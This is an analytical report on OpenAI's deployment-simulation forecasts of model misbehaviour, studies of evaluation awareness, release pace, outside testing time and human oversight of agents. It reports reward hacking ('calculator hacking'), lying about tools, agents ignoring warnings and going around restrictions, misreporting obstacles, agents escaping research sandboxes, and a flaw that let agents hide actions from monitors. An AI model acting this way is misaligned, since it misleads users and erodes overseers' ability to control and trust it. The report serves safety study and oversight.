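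Across three of the releases, forecasts and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some behaviours are a hundred times more common than others in every model, so anyone who knew that could make forecasts with a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 for a forecast that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly as GPT-5.2 had.

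### No overall gain over assuming no change

That assumption was the toughest competitor. The researchers had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat it, and they scored both methods with a standard measure of how surprising the live results were. If a method forecasts a rate *p*, and the graders find the behaviour *K* times in *N* replies, the score is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

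The simulation had the lower (better) score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three (*p* = 0.66).

The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, all per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in live use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in live use |
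|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Conceals uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method worked best for lying about tools, where the rate more than tripled and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. For fabricated facts, the simulation predicted that the rate would halve, but it rose. These two results nearly cancel out in the average.

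The score also gives more weight to common behaviours. The forecast for extremism was out by a factor of 3.5 and the one for fabricated facts by only 2.5, yet the error for fabricated facts added about 40 times as much to the score. This weighting is reasonable for predicting the total number of failures but less useful for judging danger, because a rare failure can be much more serious than a common one.

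Williams and colleagues offer two explanations for the disappointing average. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, so GPT-5.2's rate was already a good forecast. The simulation also had a fixed bias, which mattered most where rates had changed little. For eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation's forecast was closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate than GPT-5.2's rate was.

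This defence selects the behaviours by what happened after release, but a developer has to decide before release whether to believe a forecast of a large change. Compared with GPT-5.2's live rates, the GPT-5.4 forecasts implied that eight behaviours would change at least 1.5-fold. Five moved in the expected direction, but harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking moved the other way. Comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, as the researchers did in their count of 12 out of 13, is probably better because a fixed bias would affect both.

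The researchers reported two errors of their own. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made their method look better than it was. The other error weakened the standard test set. After they corrected both, the simulation's forecasts still scored better on average than those based on the standard set (*p* = 0.047). The researchers do not count this as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

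### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking. It misleads users about where a number came from, for example when someone asks for a current exchange rate and gets a calculation presented as a search result.

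When the researchers ran their automated audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1, it picked out calculator hacking, so it would have alerted OpenAI before release even if no one had suspected the behaviour in advance. However, this was a reconstruction, and the case was easy because calculator hacking was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1. The researchers also had no other case to test the audit on, because this was the only significant new misalignment that they knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the period.

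For GPT-5.4, the audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in live conversations. The researchers had predicted that no new kind would be common enough to exceed their detection threshold. They assumed that the audit would notice any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations, but one successful detection of a common behaviour is weak evidence for that assumption.

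The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would show this behavior in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. A developer who trusted the forecast would have concluded that the problem had almost disappeared, when it had more than tripled since GPT-5.2. The researchers accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

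### Separating a bad simulation from changed traffic

A forecast can fail because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of live use, or because people send the new model different requests. The researchers separated these by running one more simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 continued conversations that users had started with GPT-5.4 itself. The total error then splits into two factors:

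forecast / live rate = (*A* / *B*) × (*B* / live rate)

Here *A* is the forecast, meaning the simulated rate on the old conversations, and *B* is the simulated rate on the new ones. *A* and *B* come from the same model and simulation, so any difference between them comes from the conversations. Any difference between *B* and the live rate comes from the simulation, because the model and the kind of traffic are the same.

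Suppose that *A* is 6, *B* is 12 and the live rate is 10. The unrealistic simulation raises the forecast by a fifth, from 10 to 12, and using old conversations then halves it to 6. The two errors partly cancel, leaving the forecast 40% too low. In other cases, two large errors in opposite directions could cancel almost completely, making a forecast accurate by luck.

The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changed traffic can therefore account for at most that much of the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, so the simulation accounts for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live system, and they have since changed it. This is encouraging because engineers can fix software problems, unlike changes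 in what users ask. Only later forecasts can show whether the fix worked.

Changes in user traffic still affect misbehaviour rates, which often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models during these periods, so users may not have caused all of the variation. Either way, a rise after a release doesn't by itself show that the new model is worse. The researchers had drawn on conversations from a longer period to get broader coverage, but they now think they should have used only the most recent ones.

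### Whether models can recognise a simulation

Simulated conversations begin with real requests, so they should contain fewer of the cues that models use to recognise tests. To check this, the researchers showed complete records of GPT-5.2's conversations and tasks to separate copies of the model and asked whether each record came from an evaluation or from live use. They also used monitors to search the model's reasoning for metagaming and for statements that it was in an alignment test. The last column gives the range across six groups of conventional tests.

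| Measure | Live use | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Metagaming in the reasoning | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

GPT-5.2 recognised almost every conventional test, largely from obvious features such as exam-style questions or a request for a file with a particular name. The live conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

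The average metagaming rate of 62% for the scheming tests reflects one test more than scheming tests in general. That test, in which a model has the chance to sabotage a safety evaluation, supplied about 6,000 of the group's roughly 10,000 samples. The monitor found metagaming in 96% of that test's samples, but in none of the samples from several other tests in the group.

GPT-5.2 was no more likely to label a simulated conversation a test than a real one. This is a weaker finding than the claim in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* that the model does not realise it is being tested. A model can also notice things that it doesn't write down, as the experiments on unspoken awareness showed. Even a simulation that doesn't look like a test can give the wrong answer, since a tool that works slightly differently from the real one may change the model's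 behaviour.

Later models may be better at recognizing when they are being tested. OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* in the newsletter thezvi. OpenAI now warns that models can recognize deployment simulations, as they can ordinary tests, because simulated tools can give inconsistent answers.

### A trial with coding agents

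Tools are the main obstacle to using the method on agents. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and each can depend on files, websites and services that have changed since the original session. If researchers let an unreleased agent use the real systems, it could cause the damage they were trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model stand in for the tools. When the agent runs a command, this model writes the response that the real system would plausibly have given. They tried it on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent, and gave the stand-in model four kinds of help:

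- the record of the original session, so that it could repeat the real response to an identical command;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which it could actually run some commands;
- a database of past commands and responses from other sessions;
- access to network services that allowed it to read but not change anything.

The researchers measured realism by giving another model one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asking which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds of help, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

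The judge and the simulated tools were both based on GPT-5.4, so a more capable model might have detected differences that this one missed. The record of the original session is also less helpful when the new agent does something the old one didn't. If the old agent stopped at an access restriction and the new one bypasses it, the record doesn't show what would happen next, so the simulation has to generate its responses without that information at the moment that matters most for safety.

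To test whether the simulation was realistic, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own sessions. The rates of misaligned behaviour were close to the real ones, and OpenAI says the differences were just about within the margin of error. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the study did not compare this forecast with GPT-5.5's later behaviour. The evidence that simulation can predict a new model's behaviour is therefore weaker for agents than for chat.

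### The version with public conversations

Only a developer has recent conversations between users and its models. As OpenAI notes in a companion post, privacy usually prevents companies from sharing them, so outside evaluators generally can't use the most informative evidence. The researchers tried WildChat as a substitute. It is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users received free access to older ChatGPT models in return for letting their chats be published.

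Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts from this public data were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The public-data forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

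Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference was not statistically significant. Reasoning should matter more for identifying fabricated facts than hate speech. A grader can often recognise hate speech from the answer alone, but it counts a fact as fabricated only if the reasoning indicates that the model doubted that fact.

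An outside auditor could therefore notice that one behaviour is ten times as common as another, but would struggle to detect a 50% increase in a behaviour's frequency between releases. WildChat's conversations come from ChatGPT users, so the dataset may work less well for other companies' models. It also contains nothing like a modern agent's work.

### Six models and their response to warnings

The second study, Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), dealt with agents and a behaviour closer to loss of control. It compared how OpenAI's models respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in live work. For example, an agent fixing a fault might find a written instruction not to run a script against the live database. The agent fails if it runs the script anyway.

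All six models succeeded less often in the evaluation than in comparable live situations, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to the Spanish-language news site Infobae (*OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, 2026). The live cases came from anonymised Codex records. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of live ones.

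A developer who read only the evaluation would have thought these models more reckless than they were in live use, which is the opposite of the usual fear. Overestimating the danger is safer than underestimating it, but it can still do harm. The developer may spend months correcting a problem that barely exists outside the test, or staff may get used to explaining away bad results and dismiss one that is real.

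A model can behave better in live use than in tests and still behave badly. Infobae reports an overall success rate of 46.1% in the evaluation. If a model with that score did 37.4 points better in live use, the largest gap in the study, it would still ignore about one warning in six.

The size of the gap depends on how well the two sets of cases match, and the researchers describe the match as approximate. Evaluators tend to write difficult cases, whereas many warnings in ordinary work are clear and easy to obey. If a model obeys 90% of clear warnings and 40% of ambiguous ones in both settings, and half of the warnings in the test are ambiguous but only a tenth of those in live use are, it will score 65% in the test and 85% in live use. The different mix of warnings would produce this 20-point gap whether or not the model recognised the test.

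OpenAI adds that models with better scores in the evaluation still tended to do better in live use. The test therefore helped identify the safer model, even though it did not accurately measure how safe each one was. This helps a developer choose between two versions of a model. It helps less in deciding whether either is safe enough, because the gap varied too much between models to correct every score by the same amount. For example, if a model that scores 40% has the largest gap in the study and one that scores 50% has the smallest, their live rates are about 77% and 60%, and the order is reversed. With only six models, the study cannot show how often that would happen.

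### What the models thought the test was for

Hsu and Arnesen looked for an explanation in the models' guesses about the test's purpose. In some attempts the model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in others it thought the test was about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Agents are supposed to ignore such instructions, so a model that makes this mistake may disregard a genuine warning because it looks planted.

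Infobae reports that models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed the right purpose and in 22.8% when they guessed that the purpose was to test for prompt injection. The gaps between evaluation and live use were also largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. These are correlations, so the wrong guesses may not have caused the failures. A badly worded warning, for example, could make a model suspect an attack and also be harder to obey.

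Hsu and Arnesen tested for a cause by changing what they told the agent. Telling it only that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success. Telling it the test's correct purpose or a wrong one changed its success substantially, in opposite directions. They conclude that a model's belief about what a test measures can change its behaviour, but that recognising the test does not necessarily do so.

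The first half of this conclusion is less certain than the second. These models already mentioned being evaluated in most test cases, so telling them they were being evaluated gave them little new information. The same statement might have a larger effect in live work, where they rarely suspected a test.

The second half is also open to doubt, because telling an agent that a test measures whether it respects warnings comes close to telling it to respect them. Some of the change may therefore reflect obedience to a hint. That would still show that the framing of an evaluation can alter the result, but it would not prove that the models' own unprompted guesses had the same effect. Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by training opposite beliefs into copies of o3, and they also found that beliefs about what a grader rewards can change behaviour.

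If the explanation is right, the direction of the gap depends on the test. A model that recognises a test of honesty may behave better than it would in live use, while one that mistakes a test of caution for a test of prompt injection may behave worse. Making tests harder to recognise would help in both cases, as would checking each model's reasoning for what it thought the test was about, as long as the model writes this down.

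### Behaviour outside the samples

Both studies come from OpenAI, which built the models, chose the conversations and ran the graders. The company had good reasons to be careful, and it published results that were unfavourable to its own method. But outsiders cannot repeat the main comparisons without its private data, and the results may not apply to other developers' models and users.

Williams and colleagues also excluded much live use from the ChatGPT sample: business accounts, developers who connect to the models through their own software, Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who don't allow OpenAI to learn from their data. They measured GPT-5.4's live behaviour from the 7th to the 21st day after its release, too early to show how people use a model after months of learning its strengths. Their results cannot show how well the method would work if models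 were suddenly able or permitted to do more.

None of the 20 behaviours is an attempt to disable monitoring, copy the model to another computer or break into a system. OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Oversampling dangerous situations could lower that limit, but old conversations will not contain actions that are possible only with a new permission.

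The evidence is therefore strongest for common and mostly minor failures, where a developer can make a forecast, check it against live use within weeks and improve the method. It shows that the gap is real and can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Developers have no live rate of rare, catastrophic actions to compare with a forecast, so accurate forecasts of fabricated facts and invented tool results give little reason to trust the same method to forecast such actions.

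## Records of release pace, testing time and human supervision

OpenAI checked its forecasts for GPT-5.4 against live conversations from the 7th to the 21st day after release. In September 2026 it released one model 19 days after another and a third a week later, so a check on the same schedule would still have been running when the next model came out. The pace of releases is easy to measure because release dates are public, but it is much harder to find out how long testers had with each model or how closely people watch agents at work.

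### Release dates since August 2025

The table lists OpenAI's main general-purpose models. Dates from July 2026 come from OpenAI's list of releases and, for the last row, from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

| Model | Release | Time since previous row | Outside testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | | Unclear |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | About 3 months | Unclear |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 1 month | Unclear |
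| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | About 3 months | Unclear |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 1 to 2 months | Unclear |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 2 to 3 months | Weeks of restricted access and government review |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 days | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September 2026 | 19 days | Unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September 2026 | 7 days | Unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October 2026 | 27 days | Unclear |
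| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | 22 days | 22 days for one tester |

The five gaps since July average 26 days, but that count includes Sol, Luna and Terra, cheaper models that OpenAI sells alongside its largest one. If we count only the most capable model at each point, the last two gaps are 56 and 75 days. From GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra there were seven such gaps in about 15 months, or one release every nine or ten weeks. They did not get steadily shorter, but the number of versions has grown. At the launch of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that with so many releases it was "probably going to be hard to distinguish one from another", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says New Model Adept At Making AI Better*.

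Anthropic's releases have sped up more clearly. The 2025 dates come from Storyboard18's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 4.5 as pace of AI development accelerates* (2025), and the September 2026 dates from 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model* and Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*.

| Model | Release | Time since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | |
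| Sonnet 4.5 | Late September 2025 | 1 to 2 months |
| Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | A few weeks |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 1 month |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | Between February and July 2026 | Unclear |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Unclear |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | About 6 weeks |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 5 to 6 weeks |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 21 days |
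| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Late 2026 | Unclear |

Excluding the smaller Sonnet and Haiku models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable releases were about three months apart on average between August 2025 and February 2026 (two gaps), and five to six weeks apart from then until 22 September (six gaps). The pace increased partly because Anthropic now has two lines of large models. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that the company still recommends Opus 5.5 for everyday work and positions Fable and Mythos for harder tasks.

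Developers can and do start testing a model before they have released the previous one, so the time between releases doesn't show how long a model was tested. For example, an outside tester received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, the day OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra. Overlapping tests need more staff or computing power, though, and dates alone don't show either company's staffing.

### How long outside testers had

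In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside groups days to test new models instead of the months they once had. A person who had six months to test GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months in. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. METR also wrote that it had a relatively short time to test OpenAI's o3 model that spring.

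The most detailed timetable since then is from SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the dates are:

- 26 October: SecureBio gets access to the model
- 30 October: it delivers preliminary findings
- 6 November: OpenAI sends updated versions that are candidates for launch
- 13 November: SecureBio delivers its final report
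- 17 November: OpenAI releases the model
- 2 December: SecureBio publishes a summary

That is 18 days from access to final report, with one week to examine the launch candidates. OpenAI then had four days to act on the report. The 18-day window was longer than the "days" in the 2025 account, but about a tenth of the six months that the GPT-4 tester had.

The testing period was long enough for SecureBio to find a fault in the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra. One of SecureBio's tests asks an agent to evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. Earlier pre-release models had refused every such request, even with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off. The first version of Astra refused 2.1% of them. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, although the same help could work for a harmful sequence.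 After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request.

SecureBio found the fault as much because of its access as because of the time it had. With the filters on, every version refused every request, because the filters blocked what the model would otherwise have done. Someone who tested only the product customers receive could have spent six months on it and still recorded a perfect score. The weakness would have mattered if an attacker got past the filters or OpenAI switched them off for a trusted customer.

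Testers with similar access can still disagree. SecureBio judged GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities to be broadly similar to those of GPT-6 Astra. The newer model scored about three points higher on a virology test but lower on two other tests of knowledge. Another outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, according to thezvi's commentary on the system card. Working out why the two groups disagreed would take time, and the model went on sale four days after SecureBio's final report.

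The US government lengthened the release process for GPT-5.6. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported on 26 June that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release, with access approved customer by customer. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 as ChatGPT takes on your entire workday*, officials carried out further national security reviews during those weeks, and OpenAI got approval for the wider launch on 9 July only after more testing. Around the same time, Anthropic withdrew two models it had already released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 model family and Work tool*, the US Commerce Department had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and an emergency order then barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic, many of whose staff are foreign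 nationals, took both models offline for everyone. So a developer can recall a widely used model, at least under a legal order.

Outside groups sometimes publish tests of a model after its developer has released a newer one. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* describes tests that the two companies ran on each other's models and published in August 2025. The tests covered models that were already public, and by the time the results appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Opus 4.1. Both companies said their new models had improved, but neither had checked the other's claim.

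It is harder to tell when the companies ran their own tests. OpenAI disclosed on 18 August that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity and had confirmed it by 1 September, so staff spent at least part of those two weeks on further cyber tests. Writing for OpenAI, Lehane (2026) adds in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before the company could use it more widely internally. This checkpoint is new and comes early enough that a failure can still keep the model from reaching most employees' systems. Lehane does not say how long the evaluation took or what result would have counted as a failure.

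### Approving and interrupting agents

Once an agent is in use, much of the oversight falls to the person who gave it the task. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users can approve each action before the agent takes it, or let it take every action without asking. New users chose full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had used the agent about 750 times chose it in over 40%.

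The same experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between one instruction and the next. Anthropic thinks users change how they supervise as they gain experience, from checking each step in advance, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stepping in when something looks wrong.

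Interrupting an agent more often can substitute for approving its actions beforehand when its mistakes are reversible. If an agent starts rewriting the wrong file, someone who notices ten minutes later can undo the work. But if it deletes a live database in the third minute, interrupting it in the fourth does not help, whereas a request for approval might have prevented the deletion. More frequent interruption therefore does little about irreversible mistakes, which matter most for loss of control. The figures also compare people at different levels of experience, so some of the difference may come from cautious users giving up on the agent early, leaving the more trusting ones in the experienced group.

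Anthropic also measured how long the agent works before stopping. In the longest 0.1% of turns, this time rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. If each release had immediately led people to hand over more work, the time should have jumped after each one, so the smooth rise is some evidence against a direct link between frequent releases and looser supervision. It fits better with users slowly coming to trust the agent or giving it larger jobs.

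Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. An agent that makes fewer mistakes needs less correction, which could explain the whole fall. Some of the fall could also come from people missing mistakes, and the number of interventions alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

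Code review has a similar problem. He and colleagues (July 2026) studied 802 developers under a mandate to use AI and found an increase in the amount of work they merged, or had accepted into shared code. More merged work means less time to review each change, unless reviewers work longer hours. But the changes may be smaller or simpler than before, and automated checks may have taken over some of the routine work. The increase is evidence of a heavier load on reviewers. Determining whether they did the job worse would require the share of changes later reversed, or the number of faults that reached users, before and after the mandate.

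### Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic used to promise to pause if a model's abilities called for safeguards that the company did not have. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, no longer promises this in all circumstances. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

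By at least one measure, that condition would have released Anthropic from the promise in late 2026. Thezvi notes that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored nearly the same on an index of general capability kept by the research organisation Epoch. A company in a close race can almost always say that it has no significant lead, and that is also when it is most tempted to cut testing. The old promise was also weak, because Anthropic wrote the rule, judged whether it had been met and could rewrite it, as it did.

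Anthropic has been producing the risk reports the new policy requires. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* mentions one from August 2026 and an earlier one. SecureBio published a pilot review of the earlier report and by October was reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. With a report due every three to six months and an Opus or Fable release every five to six weeks, two to five new models will appear between reports. Anthropic also documents these models in system cards, but the August report came too early to include test results from real use of Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

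The policy change is the clearest case of a developer weakening a written commitment, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic tested any particular model less.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

In August of the same year, by contrast, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the company's largest planned training run was also on hold, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

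Astra came out on 3 September, 16 days after OpenAI announced the pause. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, some cybersecurity customers got access on the first day and other paying customers got it later, but people on the free or cheapest plans got none. This gave OpenAI a chance to see failures among fewer users, though the first customers also had the most use for Astra's riskiest abilities.

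The second pause followed an incident in which a research model got limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping. During the pause, it set teams of agents to break out of its research environments. The agents found software flaws and misconfigured services that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these. OpenAI also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. That claim doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that the monitors would detect.

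Eleven days of work produced repairs that earlier testing had not, so the pause had some benefit. However, OpenAI continued to release models, with GPT-6 Sol and Luna coming out two days into the pause and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. It had presumably finished training them beforehand. A pause in training delays models that a company would release months later, but doesn't necessarily affect those it is about to release.

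Outsiders have confirmed little of this. In late October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

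### The withheld model

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it told users about the work it had done. She said that a model that gives up at the first obstacle is of little use, but one that never gives up may go around restrictions to finish the job. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, adds that GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than earlier models.

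This is stronger evidence than a pause, because OpenAI gave up a finished product it could have sold. It also shows a pre-release evaluation working as intended. The fault concerned propensity, which is harder to test than capability, and OpenAI acted on it without waiting for an accident involving customers.

Seven weeks later the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the system card, which thezvi quotes, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That resembles one of the two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. The two models may show the problem to very different degrees, and OpenAI itself published the finding. But without the withheld model's scores, outsiders can't tell whether its successor met the same standard or a lower one.

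On 18 November, the day after that release, OpenAI said that its new requirements slow releases down. The requirements include safety cases, a safety review at each stage and wider monitoring. The gap between the last two Astra models was 75 days, compared with 56 days for the gap before it, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement. However, the withheld model, GPT-6.1 Astra, accounts for the difference. If it had come out in mid-October, there would have been two gaps of about five or six weeks. To distinguish a general slowdown from one cancelled release, we would need to know the release dates OpenAI originally planned.

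OpenAI has since asked other developers to accept similar limits. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, reports that the company wants developers to show that their safeguards work before they pass agreed thresholds, and that it describes its own pause as a competitive disadvantage. The proposal does not set the thresholds.

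### Evaluators inside the companies

In September both companies promised to let outside evaluators work on their premises. The evaluators could then follow a model through training, rather than having to test it in the last three weeks before launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the evaluators would have "employee-like access".

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to that description. CNA reports that by 15 October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto findings about risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing the redacted content.

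Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR, which is in the highest of three access tiers the company is setting up. SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. The consulting firm Accenture will also have evaluators inside Anthropic, through its AI business Faculty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

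OpenAI began later and offered less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations:

- Apollo Research will look for attempts by models to subvert their developers' control.
- METR will run two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests.
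- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Staff who know about a problem may be reluctant to raise it under those terms. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

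Thezvi quotes Apollo's terms for publication, under which OpenAI may redact confidential information but can't remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain its own limits as essential, and this right at least lets readers know where the gaps are.

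The announcement came after OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, who later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He called "employee-like access" an overpromise that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. He had reason to be critical of the company, but the published terms support his claim about access.

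METR has published a report on Anthropic. According to *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news article from Denar.mk, the report found that internal models roughly double the pace of the company's AI progress, with much uncertainty. It is unclear whether the team inside Anthropic wrote the report. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. At its recent rate of one launch every 26 days, OpenAI will launch four or five more models before the team leaves in March 2027. The team's findings may still be useful for those models if it examines how OpenAI trains and monitors them all, which is a better use of four months than assessing one version.

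### Whether oversight has become thinner

To show a decline, we would need the same measure at two times, such as hours of testing per release or the faults that reviewers miss. We have two figures for how long outside testers get, and they suggest an increase, from days in spring 2025 to about three weeks in autumn 2026. But the figures come from different testers working on different models, and a company may give some groups three weeks and others three days.

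Testers may also learn less about a model's propensities from 18 days of testing in 2026 than they would have in 2025. When Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it said the two models more often suspected that they were being evaluated than any of its other recent models did, which made it harder to judge how they would behave in real conditions.

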